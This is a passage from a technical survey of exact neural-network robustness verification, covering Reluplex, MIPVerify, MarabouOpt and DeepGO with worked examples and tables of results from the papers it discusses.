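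- If a variable is outside its bounds, a simplex step brings it back by changing other variables that the network's equations link to it. If none of them has room to move in the right direction, the constraints contradict each other and the query has no solution.
- If all the bounds hold but some ReLU's output does not match its input, the solver changes one of the two to fit the other. This repair may push another variable out of bounds, which the solver then has to correct.
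- If the same ReLU keeps breaking, the solver splits the query into one case where the ReLU is on and another where it is off. Katz and colleagues' program does this once it has made five attempts at repairing a ReLU.

When all the bounds hold and every ReLU's output is correct for its input, the values are the ones the network computes for some input, and that input is an adversarial example.

In the one-input network, a query for the ball of radius 0.35 looks for an x between −0.35 and 0.35 with a margin of at most zero. One possible run starts at x = 0 with both ReLU outputs set to zero:

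| Step | x | First ReLU (input, output) | Second ReLU (input, output) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1, 0 | −0.2, 0 | 1 |
| Raise the first output to lower the margin | 0 | 0.1, 0.5 | −0.2, 0 | 0 |
| Repair the first output | 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.08 | 0 |
| Repair the second input | −0.28 | −0.18, 0.1 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0 |
| Repair the first output | −0.28 | −0.18, 0 | 0.08, 0.1 | 0 |
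| Repair the second input | −0.3 | −0.2, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |

Whenever a repair lowers the first output, the second output rises to keep the margin at zero. The run ends at the adversarial example x = −0.3 without any splits. This is the nearest one, but in general the solver may return any adversarial example in the ball.

The ball of radius 0.25 contains no adversarial example, so no sequence of repairs can succeed. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, points out that without splits the solver could alternate forever between fixing a bound and fixing a ReLU. The linear constraints alone can't rule out an adversarial example, because they allow the same impossible margin of −0.2 as interval arithmetic. Suppose the solver splits on the second ReLU. If it is on, x is at most −0.2, which forces the first ReLU off, and the margin is at least 0.5. If it is off, the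 margin is at least 0.3. Both cases contradict the requirement that the margin be at most zero, so the ball is safe.

This is a form of branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem into parts and discards each part whose bounds rule out a solution. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) makes this connection and compares the bounds that different solvers use. For an undecided ReLU, Reluplex only limits the output to at most u, the largest possible input, whereas the triangle described earlier has a sloping upper edge. With the triangle, the ball of radius 0.25 needs no split.

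In the example, splitting at one ReLU also settled the other. Reluplex tightens the bounds on its variables to find such consequences. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest. The solver also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the solver can undo the last three at once instead of working through their other cases. Even so, proving one property on 41 of these networks took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total.

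General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. With a limit of four hours per query, Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries, each in at most 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and no other solver solved more than two. But all eight queries had solutions, so this comparison doesn't measure how fast Reluplex proves a ball safe.

Those proofs take much longer as the ball grows. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex proved an L-infinity radius of 0.01 safe in 6 seconds, 0.05 in 22 minutes and 0.1 in 4 hours. For another input, it found an adversarial example within 0.05 in 24 seconds but needed 10 minutes to prove there was none within 0.025. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a version of the solver for convolutional networks.

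Katz and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but their program uses floating-point numbers because computing with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. The program checks the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex pivots and recomputes its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to find inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. The word "provably" in the title of the 2018 version is therefore justified only if rounding errors did not affect the results.

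### Searching for the nearest example

Katz and colleagues had already suggested using binary search to turn these answers into a radius. Carlini and colleagues did so for one wrong class at a time, searching for the nearest input that the network assigns to that class. An image's maximum safe radius is therefore the smallest of the distances for its nine wrong classes. The queries for different classes are independent and can run on separate machines. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cut a similar check from 10.6 hours to 2.5 by dividing it among five machines.

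The search needs a radius known to be unsafe, which Carlini and colleagues took from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. The attack uses gradient steps to minimise the distance from the original image plus a penalty, which is a constant times the amount by which the target class's score falls short of the highest other score. Reluplex queries are slow, so a close starting point saves a lot of time. The search takes six queries to narrow its bracket to at most 0.001 if it starts from an L-infinity distance of 0.063, the attack's average on the ordinary network, but would take ten if it started from 1, the largest possible L-infinity distance.

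A tolerance of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image. On the ordinary network, where the L-infinity distances found were around 0.04, this is 2.6% of the distance. That is small enough to detect when an attack's adversarial example is 10% farther away than the nearest one, but the tolerance alone could explain a difference of one or two per cent on a single image.

L-infinity distance is easy to give to Reluplex, because it only limits the range of each pixel. L1 distance is a sum of absolute values, which are not linear. Carlini and colleagues wrote them as ReLUs:

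|z| = ReLU(2z) − z

The expression 2·ReLU(z) − z equals z when z is positive and −z when z is negative. The solver needed no changes, but each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels now required its own ReLU, so a network with 72 ReLUs became a problem with 856. Some of the new ReLUs are easy to settle because the sign of the pixel's change is known in advance. A black pixel, for example, can only become lighter. But L1 searches also start from much larger distances. Starting from the attack's average of 7.551, a search takes 13 queries to reach the tolerance.

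### The runs and their results

The network had three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs and about 20,000 weights, and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues compared it with a second version trained adversarially with the method of Madry and colleagues, which generates training examples with a strong iterative attack. They ran one search for each of nine target classes on each of ten images, which made 90 searches per network and distance metric, or 360 in all.

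Many searches ran out of time, and for these Carlini and colleagues used the smallest distance that the search had shown to be unsafe. The averages over all 90 runs therefore mix ground truths with upper bounds from the attack, some of which Reluplex had improved. The last column gives the average reduction in distance compared with the CW attack.

| Network and distance | Runs included | CW attack | Best distance found | Average reduction |
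|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
| | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 4.5% |

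As with exact star sets, the number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of which searches will finish. Reluplex proved many properties of the larger ACAS Xu networks, but it finished fewer than half of the L-infinity searches on the ordinary network here, which has 784 inputs and only 72 ReLUs.

The finished runs are also atypical. For the ordinary network under L-infinity, the two rows together imply that the attack's distance averaged about 0.078 on the 52 unfinished runs, compared with 0.042 on the 38 that finished. Searches were more likely to finish when an adversarial example was close, probably because fewer ReLUs can switch in a small ball. On the unfinished runs, Reluplex had improved on the attack by only about 2% when time ran out. The 6.0% average over all 90 runs therefore underestimates how far the attack was from the optimum.

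### How good the attack was

Under L-infinity distance, the ground truths were about 12% closer than the attack's examples on both networks. Carlini and colleagues describe the attack as "within 11.6% of the ground truth", but their percentages are relative to the attack's distance. Relative to the ground-truth distance, the attack's examples were about 13% farther away, which matches the upper figure in the 2018 version's conclusion. For L1 distance on the adversarially trained network, they were nearly 7% farther away. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the six L1 runs that finished on the ordinary network.

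These averages include some much larger misses. In many runs the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's, so the attack had overestimated the distance by 43% to 67%. If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too. For example, on the adversarially trained network, the ground truths for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% closer. With only ten images, a few difficult ones can therefore greatly affect the averages.

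The cause is the same as in the one-input network, where the gradient attack stopped at 0.4. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image led away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a more distant one. The attack found the nearest example much more often when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image a small step towards it. This suggests that better starting points would improve the attack, although a real attacker doesn't know which way to move the image.

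The same attack's average error was much larger, about 46%, in Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert tests, which used L2 distance and different networks. The error measured on one network therefore can't be used to reliably correct the attack's results on another.

### What adversarial training changed

To evaluate the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both networks. The mean distance to the nearest adversarial example of the target class rose from 0.039 to 0.165. They call this a 423% improvement, but 0.165 is 4.23 times 0.039, so the increase is 323%.

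Even a factor of 4.2 is probably too high for the full set of runs. Of the 38 searches that finished on the ordinary network, 35 also finished on the other, so the comparison mostly selects cases where the ordinary network had an adversarial example nearby, and those cases have the most room for improvement. The same selection affects the attack's distances, which are available for every run. They rose by a factor of 4.3 on the 35 shared runs but only 3.5 on all 90. The best distances found rose by a factor of 3.3 on all 90, from 0.061 to 0.203, but that figure is uncertain because 52 of the ordinary network's distances are only upper bounds. If the unfinished runs had ended 12% below the attack's distance, as the finished ones did on average, the factor would be about 3.6.

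The attack alone would have given almost the same estimate of the improvement, but it couldn't have ruled out that adversarial training had merely made the nearest examples harder to find. In that case, the attack would have overestimated the distance to the nearest example by more on the trained network than on the ordinary one. On the 35 shared runs, the ground truths were 12.3% closer than the attack's examples on the ordinary network and 11.2% closer on the trained one, so there is no sign that this happened. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the training had not overfitted to the attack it used. They believe this was the first proof of increased robustness for a defence whose design did not include such a proof.

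The evidence of a benefit is much weaker under L1 distance. Over all 90 runs, the best distances found rose only from 7.492 to 8.128, or about 8%. Most of the ordinary network's L1 searches didn't finish, so its true distances may be well below 7.492, which would make the real improvement larger. A smaller benefit would not be surprising, because the attack used in training limits L-infinity distance, the largest change to any one pixel.

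In seven of the 35 shared runs, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%. Reporting only the overall mean would have hidden this. These results don't show that the maximum safe radius fell for any image, because each run covers only one target class. If the nearest "3" moves closer to an image of a 7, but a "1" is closer than the "3" was before or after the move, the image's radius is unchanged. To find the radius, all nine searches must finish, or the unfinished ones must have proved a safe distance at least as large as the smallest ground-truth distance.

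Each finished search gives a guarantee about only one image, one target class and one network, so the results don't prove that adversarial training works in general. Carlini and colleagues limit their claims to the networks and inputs they tested. A different training run could produce different distances. Network size may also matter, because Madry and colleagues found adversarial training effective for networks with enough capacity, and 72 ReLUs is very few.

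Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was so much easier to verify. Its adversarial examples were further away, which should have made the searches slower, yet 81 of its 90 L-infinity searches finished, compared with 38 on the ordinary network. Carlini and colleagues suspected that its ReLUs switched less often, so they counted how many changed state between each original image and the adversarial example found for it. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks. But this count compares only two points, and a ReLU can have the same state at both and still switch elsewhere in the ball. Reluplex may have to split on those ReLUs too, so their explanation could still be correct.

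## MIPVerify: solving for the nearest adversarial example directly

Reluplex checks one radius at a time, so finding a nearest adversarial example takes a series of slow queries. A mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, can find one in a single run. The program minimises the distance from the original input, and its constraints require the network to classify the new input differently. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, a verifier that uses this method. MIPVerify later computed the exact distances in the UG100 dataset.

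### The network as a set of inequalities

Only the ReLUs need special treatment, because the rest of the network is already linear. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. MIPVerify gives the ReLU a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities for its output y:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

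If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. In each case, the remaining inequality holds because z lies between l and u.

For the one-input network, an attack has already found an adversarial example at 0.4, so the program only needs to search from −0.4 to 0.4. On that range, the first ReLU's input lies in [−0.3, 0.5] and the second's in [−0.6, 0.2]. The whole program is to minimise d subject to:

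- d ≥ x and d ≥ −x
- −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.4
- z_1 = x + 0.1 and z_2 = −x − 0.2
- y_1 ≥ 0, y_1 ≥ z_1, y_1 ≤ 0.5·a_1, y_1 ≤ z_1 + 0.3·(1 − a_1)
- y_2 ≥ 0, y_2 ≥ z_2, y_2 ≤ 0.2·a_2, y_2 ≤ z_2 + 0.6·(1 − a_2)
- 1 − 2y_1 − 10y_2 ≤ 0
- a_1 and a_2 are each 0 or 1

The first line makes d at least |x|, and minimising d makes the two equal. The second-last line requires a margin of zero or less. With two binary variables, there are four cases:

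| a_1 | a_2 | Requirements on x | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x ≥ −0.1 and 0.8 − 2x ≤ 0 | 0.4, at x = 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | x ≤ −0.2 and 3 + 10x ≤ 0 | 0.3, at x = −0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | margin is always 1 | no solution |
| 1 | 1 | x ≥ −0.1 and x ≤ −0.2 | no solution |

The optimum is d = 0.3 at x = −0.3.

A solver can't list every case for a large network, so it uses branch and bound. It first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxed program allows everything the original allows and more, so its smallest d is never above the true one. The solver then fixes the binary variables one at a time:

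1. With neither variable fixed, the smallest d is 0. The relaxed constraints allow a margin of −0.5 at x = 0, where the true margin is 0.8.
2. With a_2 = 0, the smallest d is 0.4. At this solution a_1 is exactly 1, so x = 0.4 is a real adversarial example.
3. With a_2 = 1, the smallest d is about 0.286, but a_1 is a fraction there, so the solution doesn't correspond to a real output of the network.
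4. With a_2 = 1 and a_1 = 0, the smallest d is 0.3, at x = −0.3. With both equal to 1, there is no solution. No unexplored case remains, and 0.3 is the minimum.

After the third step, the solver has proved that the radius lies between 0.286 and 0.4. A run stopped early therefore still gives a certified lower bound and, if the solver has found any adversarial example, an upper bound. Solvers normally stop once the two bounds agree to within a small tolerance.

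The same program works for other distances. For L-infinity, a single variable d must be at least as large as the change in every pixel. For L1, each pixel has its own variable and the program minimises their sum. L2 makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver. None of the three needs more binary variables, whereas Carlini and colleagues had to add 784 ReLUs to use L1 distance with Reluplex. MIPVerify can also cover all the wrong classes in one program, by using a few extra binary variables to pick out the highest-scoring one. The optimum is then the maximum safe radius.

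### Why tight bounds matter

When a can take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe the same triangle that Tran and colleagues used for star sets. The closer l and u are to zero, the smaller the triangle, and the fewer cases the solver has to explore. Several earlier programs replaced l with −M and u with M. In the example, M would be 0.5 for the first ReLU and 0.6 for the second. The relaxed margin at x = 0 would then fall from −0.5 to −1.6, further from the true value of 0.8.

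If a ReLU's bounds show that it is always on or always off, it needs no binary variable, and each variable removed halves the number of possible cases. For example, on the ball of radius 0.2, the second ReLU of the one-input network is always off, so a_1 is the only binary variable left.

Tight bounds take time to compute, however. Interval arithmetic is almost free but loose in deeper layers. A linear program that includes all the earlier layers, with their binary variables relaxed, gives better bounds but takes much longer. Tjeng and colleagues use a procedure called progressive bounds tightening, which solves linear programs only where they might help. For each ReLU, it works as follows:

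1. Compute an upper bound on z with interval arithmetic. If it is at most zero, the ReLU is always off, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is at least zero, the ReLU is always on, so stop.
3. Otherwise, solve a linear program for a better upper bound, and stop if it is at most zero.
4. Solve another for a better lower bound, and stop if it is at least zero.
5. If the ReLU is still undecided, give it a binary variable and use the best bounds found.

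Suppose the one-input network had another layer, with a ReLU whose input was the margin. On the ball of radius 0.25, interval arithmetic bounds this input between −0.2 and 1, so the ReLU could be on or off. The linear program raises the lower bound to 0.3, so the ReLU is always on and needs no binary variable.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact bounds in the first layer because the pixels vary independently, so the procedure skips the linear programs there. It also drops any output class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score, since the network can never predict that class.

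The triangle is the tightest relaxation when only the bounds on z are known. But z is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and constraints that use those outputs directly can be tighter. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives an encoding that does this with one binary variable per ReLU, though it requires an exponential number of inequalities.

### What each improvement contributes

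To measure the effect of these choices, Tjeng and colleagues removed them from MIPVerify one at a time. The test network was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst error near each image. The task was to decide whether the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around each test image was safe.

| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Mean cases explored | Timed out |
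|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every bound | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Bounds computed for all valid images, not just the ball | 1.49 | 56.47 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| One number M instead of l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

Progressive tightening halves the total time. Without separate values of l and u, MIPVerify is about 1,300 times slower. The third version also needed a one-off calculation of about an hour, which is not included in the table because its results can be reused for every image.

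Four earlier mixed-integer verifiers lacked some of these features. None had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues used the table to estimate that MIPVerify would be at least ten times faster than one of them and several orders of magnitude faster than the other three. These estimates may be wrong, because the earlier programs differed from MIPVerify in other ways.

The third version also shows a difficulty with computing minimum distances. When the verifier checks a ball of radius 0.1, it can compute bounds for that ball alone. A program that minimises distance starts without such a limit, and the paper's basic version allows any valid image. An attack can supply a limit, as in the one-input example, but the resulting ball may still be large.

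### Minimum distances on small networks

Tjeng and colleagues tested direct minimisation on two MNIST networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and one with three. They ran it on 100 images to find the nearest adversarial example of a chosen target class, and every run finished. Under L-infinity distance, MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

The Reluplex times come from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which measured them on a single processor core, whereas MIPVerify ran on eight. The extra cores could account for a factor of about eight, which leaves most of the speed-up unexplained. MIPVerify also found exact L1 and L2 distances, for which there were no Reluplex results on these networks.

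The same two networks show how far certified lower bounds can fall short. The earlier paper lists these averages for L-infinity distance:

| Hidden layers | Best certified lower bound | Exact distance (Reluplex) | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

The lower bound is 41% of the exact distance for the smaller network and 36% for the larger one. The attack overestimates the distance by 4% and 19%, respectively, so it is much closer to the exact distance for both networks. Adding a layer made both estimates worse. For L1 distance on the two-layer network, the certified bound was 4.86 and the attack's distance was 11.48, so before MIPVerify the average was known only to lie between them. Tjeng and colleagues report that the certified bounds were well below the exact distances under all three measures.

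These networks were not trained for robustness. Certified bounds are often much tighter on networks trained with the same bounding method, so the gap here is not typical of all networks.

### Large networks at a fixed radius

MIPVerify is best known for handling networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but for those networks Tjeng and colleagues checked whether a ball of fixed radius contained an adversarial example, rather than finding the nearest one. A fixed-radius program can also maximise the wrong class's lead inside the ball, as in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025), but the solution may lie anywhere in the ball.

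The results below use L-infinity distance. Each percentage is a share of the whole test set and includes images that the network misclassifies without any change. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves.

| Network and radius | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Unsafe, found by PGD | Unsafe, found by MIPVerify | Not proved safe | Mean time (s) |
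|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 |
| Same design, adversarially trained, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 136 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% | 46 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 15 |

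In the first row, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test set and proved that the other 95.62% had none within 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as the first exact result of its kind for an MNIST classifier. The network misclassified 1.89% of the unchanged images, so about 2.5% were classified correctly but had an adversarial example within that distance. Checking the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

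As with Reluplex, the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how long a network takes to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs took longest because the verifier could not determine in advance whether most of them were active or inactive, while fewer than 2% were undecided in the largest network. Training also affects the time. The first two networks have the same design, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long per image. The largest network also misclassifies 73% of unchanged photographs.

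The ball of radius 0.1 was especially easy to verify for the first network, which had been trained for robustness at that radius. The solver needed no branching for more than 95% of images. When Tjeng and colleagues increased the radius beyond 0.102, the number of undecided ReLUs rose sharply. For the 95.62% of images that are safe at 0.1, the nearest adversarial example lies further out, so finding it would mean solving harder problems than those in the table.

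They measured minimum distances on this design for images with an adversarial example inside the ball. They took four versions, with training radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distance in steps of 0.01, and counted how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close, but its success rate dropped steeply as the distance approached the training radius. At radius 0.4, PGD found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the test set, while the exact figure was 48.98%. A developer could exploit this weakness in PGD by training a network so that most of its nearest adversarial examples lie just inside the tested radius, which would make the network look robust under PGD when it isn't.

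Changing the network can also make it easier to verify, though the proofs then apply only to the modified network. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights to zero. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average verification time fell from 312 seconds to 70. The share of images not proved safe fell from 30.81% to 18.26%.

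### The smallest distance for a whole class

MIPVerify finds the minimum distance to an adversarial example for one image. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, had earlier used a mixed-integer program to find a minimum over every input that a network assigns to a given class. Their program minimises the L1 distance between the original input and the changed one. Both inputs are variables, so the program has to represent the network's calculation twice.

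Without a further condition, the minimum distance would be zero, because some inputs lie exactly on the decision boundary. The program therefore considers only inputs for which the class's probability is at least α times that of any other class. In a game-playing network with 27 inputs and 15 neurons, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 increased the minimum distance from 0.15 to 1.27.

This quantity also differs from a maximum safe radius because Cheng and colleagues, in their experiments, required at least two other classes to match or overtake the original one. A single class can overtake it at a smaller distance, so the network's answer may change within the reported distance. Requiring only one class would give a lower bound on the L1 safe radius of every sufficiently confident input.

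Searching over all inputs takes a lot of computation. For a highway-driving network with 60 inputs and 70 neurons, the search took 37 minutes with 360-fold parallel computing, at an α of about 2.3. For another driving network, Cheng and colleagues used an α of 78, which made the problem easier but restricted the result to extremely confident answers. They acknowledge that their method sometimes depends on such high values.

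For MNIST, they only checked single images against fixed limits. Their program used one number M for each ReLU. With M set to 10,000 everywhere, it settled 12 of 20 checks within an hour each. Computing M by interval arithmetic raised this to 13. It settled 18 when they computed each M with a small mixed-integer program covering the previous few layers and set the solver to branch on early layers first. The extra work helped only on hard cases, and one check that had taken under a second now took more than five minutes.

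Cheng and colleagues warn that the small programs give correct bounds only if the solver finishes them. Tjeng and colleagues disagree, because a solver that stops early has still proved a bound on the optimum that is safe to use, even if it is loose.

### Optimisation inside a verifier

In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead built MarabouOpt by adding optimisation to an existing verifier, Marabou, which implements the Reluplex algorithm. Reluplex normally stops at the first adversarial example it finds, but MarabouOpt records that example's distance from the input and keeps searching, discarding any branch whose lower bound shows that it can't contain a closer one. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed, the linear program is exact, so the search always finds the true minimum if it has enough time.

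Like Reluplex, MarabouOpt omits the sloping upper edge of the triangle from its linear programs. In the one-input network with the second ReLU on, these programs give a lower bound of 0.2 on the distance unless the solver tightens the first ReLU's bounds again. The mixed-integer program gives 0.286, and a weaker bound rules out fewer branches.

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with a binary search that repeatedly called ordinary Marabou to reach a tolerance of 0.0001. Each run had one processor and a two-hour time limit.

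| Task | Instances | MIPVerify | Repeated queries | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, minimum L-infinity distance | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu, minimum change in one input | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Aircraft position from camera images, largest output | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |

Only the first two tasks minimise a distance, and the second measures the change in just one of the five inputs. The MNIST task is the closest to computing a maximum safe radius, although it used one target class per image and searched only up to a distance of 0.05. On that task, repeated queries solved twice as many instances as MarabouOpt. Strong and colleagues found this surprising but did not explain it.

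The size of the region may be the reason. The binary search began with a ball of radius 0.025, where fewer ReLUs can switch, and if it found an adversarial example there, it never had to examine the larger ball. MarabouOpt had to search the whole ball of radius 0.05 from the start. MIPVerify did too, yet it solved the most instances, so minimising directly is not in itself a disadvantage if the bounds are good enough. Across all four tasks, MIPVerify and MarabouOpt together solved more than 99% of the instances that any method solved, and each solved dozens that the other methods could not.

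Among the solved MNIST instances, the distance also varies within a single network. On the smallest network, which has 100 ReLUs, a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to get one image classified as a "1", while getting another classified as a "7" took a change of 0.048.

### Programs designed by a language model

Two equivalent mixed-integer programs can take very different times to solve. In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for faster programs by having a language model write variants of a program, timing them with a commercial solver, and asking the model to combine and improve the best. One of their test problems was to find the minimum L1 distance to an adversarial example of a chosen class. On 100 hard instances with a limit of ten minutes each, the solver solved 71 with the standard program and 86 with the evolved one. The average time, calculated so that a few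 very slow instances don't dominate it, fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds.

The evolved program splits each pixel's change into an increase and a decrease, each with its own limit, and replaces the single number M with separate bounds l and u. MIPVerify already used separate bounds, and removing them caused by far the largest slowdown in its tests. Yuan and colleagues cite MIPVerify's paper for their standard program, but that program is weaker than MIPVerify, so the comparison doesn't show an improvement over MIPVerify. Adding the triangle's constraints to the standard program raised the number solved only from 71 to 73, which suggests that the split variables may have helped too.

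FormuEvo accepts a new program if its optimum matches the known answer on a set of test instances. Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the program is correct for every network, and an extra constraint could make a reported radius too large. But the evolved program is short enough to check by hand, and it uses the same four inequalities for each ReLU as MIPVerify.

Direct optimisation can handle much larger networks if it doesn't have to prove that the adversarial example it finds is the nearest. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025) generates adversarial MNIST images for networks with up to 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer. These networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so there are no linear regions to enumerate. General nonlinear solvers usually guarantee only that no better solution lies nearby, so the distance to any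 adversarial image they find is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius.

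## DeepGO: output ranges from a Lipschitz constant

The methods so far work through a network's ReLUs, so their cost depends on how many of them can switch. The tool DeepGO, by Ruan and colleagues, only runs the network on chosen inputs. It combines the outputs with a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how far the output can move between one tested input and the next. The method therefore also works for layers that are not piecewise linear, such as sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers. (Softmax turns a network's scores into confidences that add up to 1.)

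### The reachability problem

The user chooses a box X′ of inputs, in which each coordinate has its own range, and a Lipschitz-continuous function o of the network's outputs f(x), such as the confidence in one class. Let w(x) = o(f(x)). The task is to find two numbers l and u such that

min w − ε ≤ l ≤ min w + ε and max w − ε ≤ u ≤ max w + ε,

where both the minimum and the maximum are over X′. This is the definition in the conference paper by Ruan and colleagues. Their longer online version keeps only the conditions l ≥ min w − ε and u ≤ max w + ε, which would accept an l far above the minimum.

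In the earlier safety test, o is the largest lead of any class over the original class, and it must never exceed zero. The printed formula includes the original class, whose lead over itself is always zero, so o never falls below zero. An error of ε is then enough to confuse a very safe box with a slightly unsafe one. Without the original class, o is the negative of the margin g, so the example below uses w = g and minimizes it.

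### The sawtooth bound

If K is a Lipschitz constant of w, then evaluating w at a point y limits its value everywhere else:

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y|

With one input, the right-hand side is an upside-down V with its peak at y. Taking the highest of these bounds at each x gives a sawtooth line that never rises above w. Between neighbouring evaluated points a and b, the line falling from a meets the line rising to b where

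w(a) − K(x − a) = w(b) − K(b − x).

Solving for x gives the bottom of the tooth, and substituting x back gives its height z:

x = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K)

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

DeepGO next evaluates the network at the bottom of the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones. The value at the bottom of the lowest tooth is a lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest value found so far is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds differ by at most ε. To find a maximum, DeepGO applies the same steps to −w.

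For the one-input network on [−0.25, 0.25], the steepest slope is 10, so K = 10. The margins at the ends are 0.5 and 0.3. The only tooth has its bottom at x = 0 − (0.3 − 0.5)/20 = 0.01, at a height of 0.4 − 2.5 = −2.1. The margin there is actually 0.78, and both new teeth reach down to −0.66. The search continues as follows:

| Point evaluated | Margin | Lower bound on minimum | Upper bound on minimum |
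|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.3 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | −0.66 | 0.3 |
| −0.134 | 1 | −0.66 | 0.3 |
| 0.154 | 0.492 | −0.084 | 0.3 |
| 0.0964 | 0.607 | −0.084 | 0.3 |
| 0.2116 | 0.377 | 0.146 | 0.3 |

After seven evaluations, the lower bound is positive, so the ball is safe. Plain interval arithmetic would have to split the ball in two to prove this.

The bottoms of the two new teeth are always level, halfway between the old bottom and the newly measured value. The lower bound therefore often takes two evaluations to rise, although Ruan and colleagues state in their convergence proof that it rises with every evaluation. They also infer that the bound must converge to the minimum because it keeps rising and never exceeds it. That doesn't follow, because a rising sequence can converge to a value below the minimum.

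The result is still true, and we can prove it from the distances between evaluated points. Until the search stops, the lower bound l is less than u − ε, where u is the smallest value found. The next point x lies at the bottom of the lowest tooth, so w(y) − K|x − y| ≤ l for every point y evaluated earlier. Since w(y) is at least u, K|x − y| must be greater than ε. Every new point is therefore more than ε/K from all the earlier ones, and an interval can contain only finitely many such points. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 would need at most 100 evaluations.

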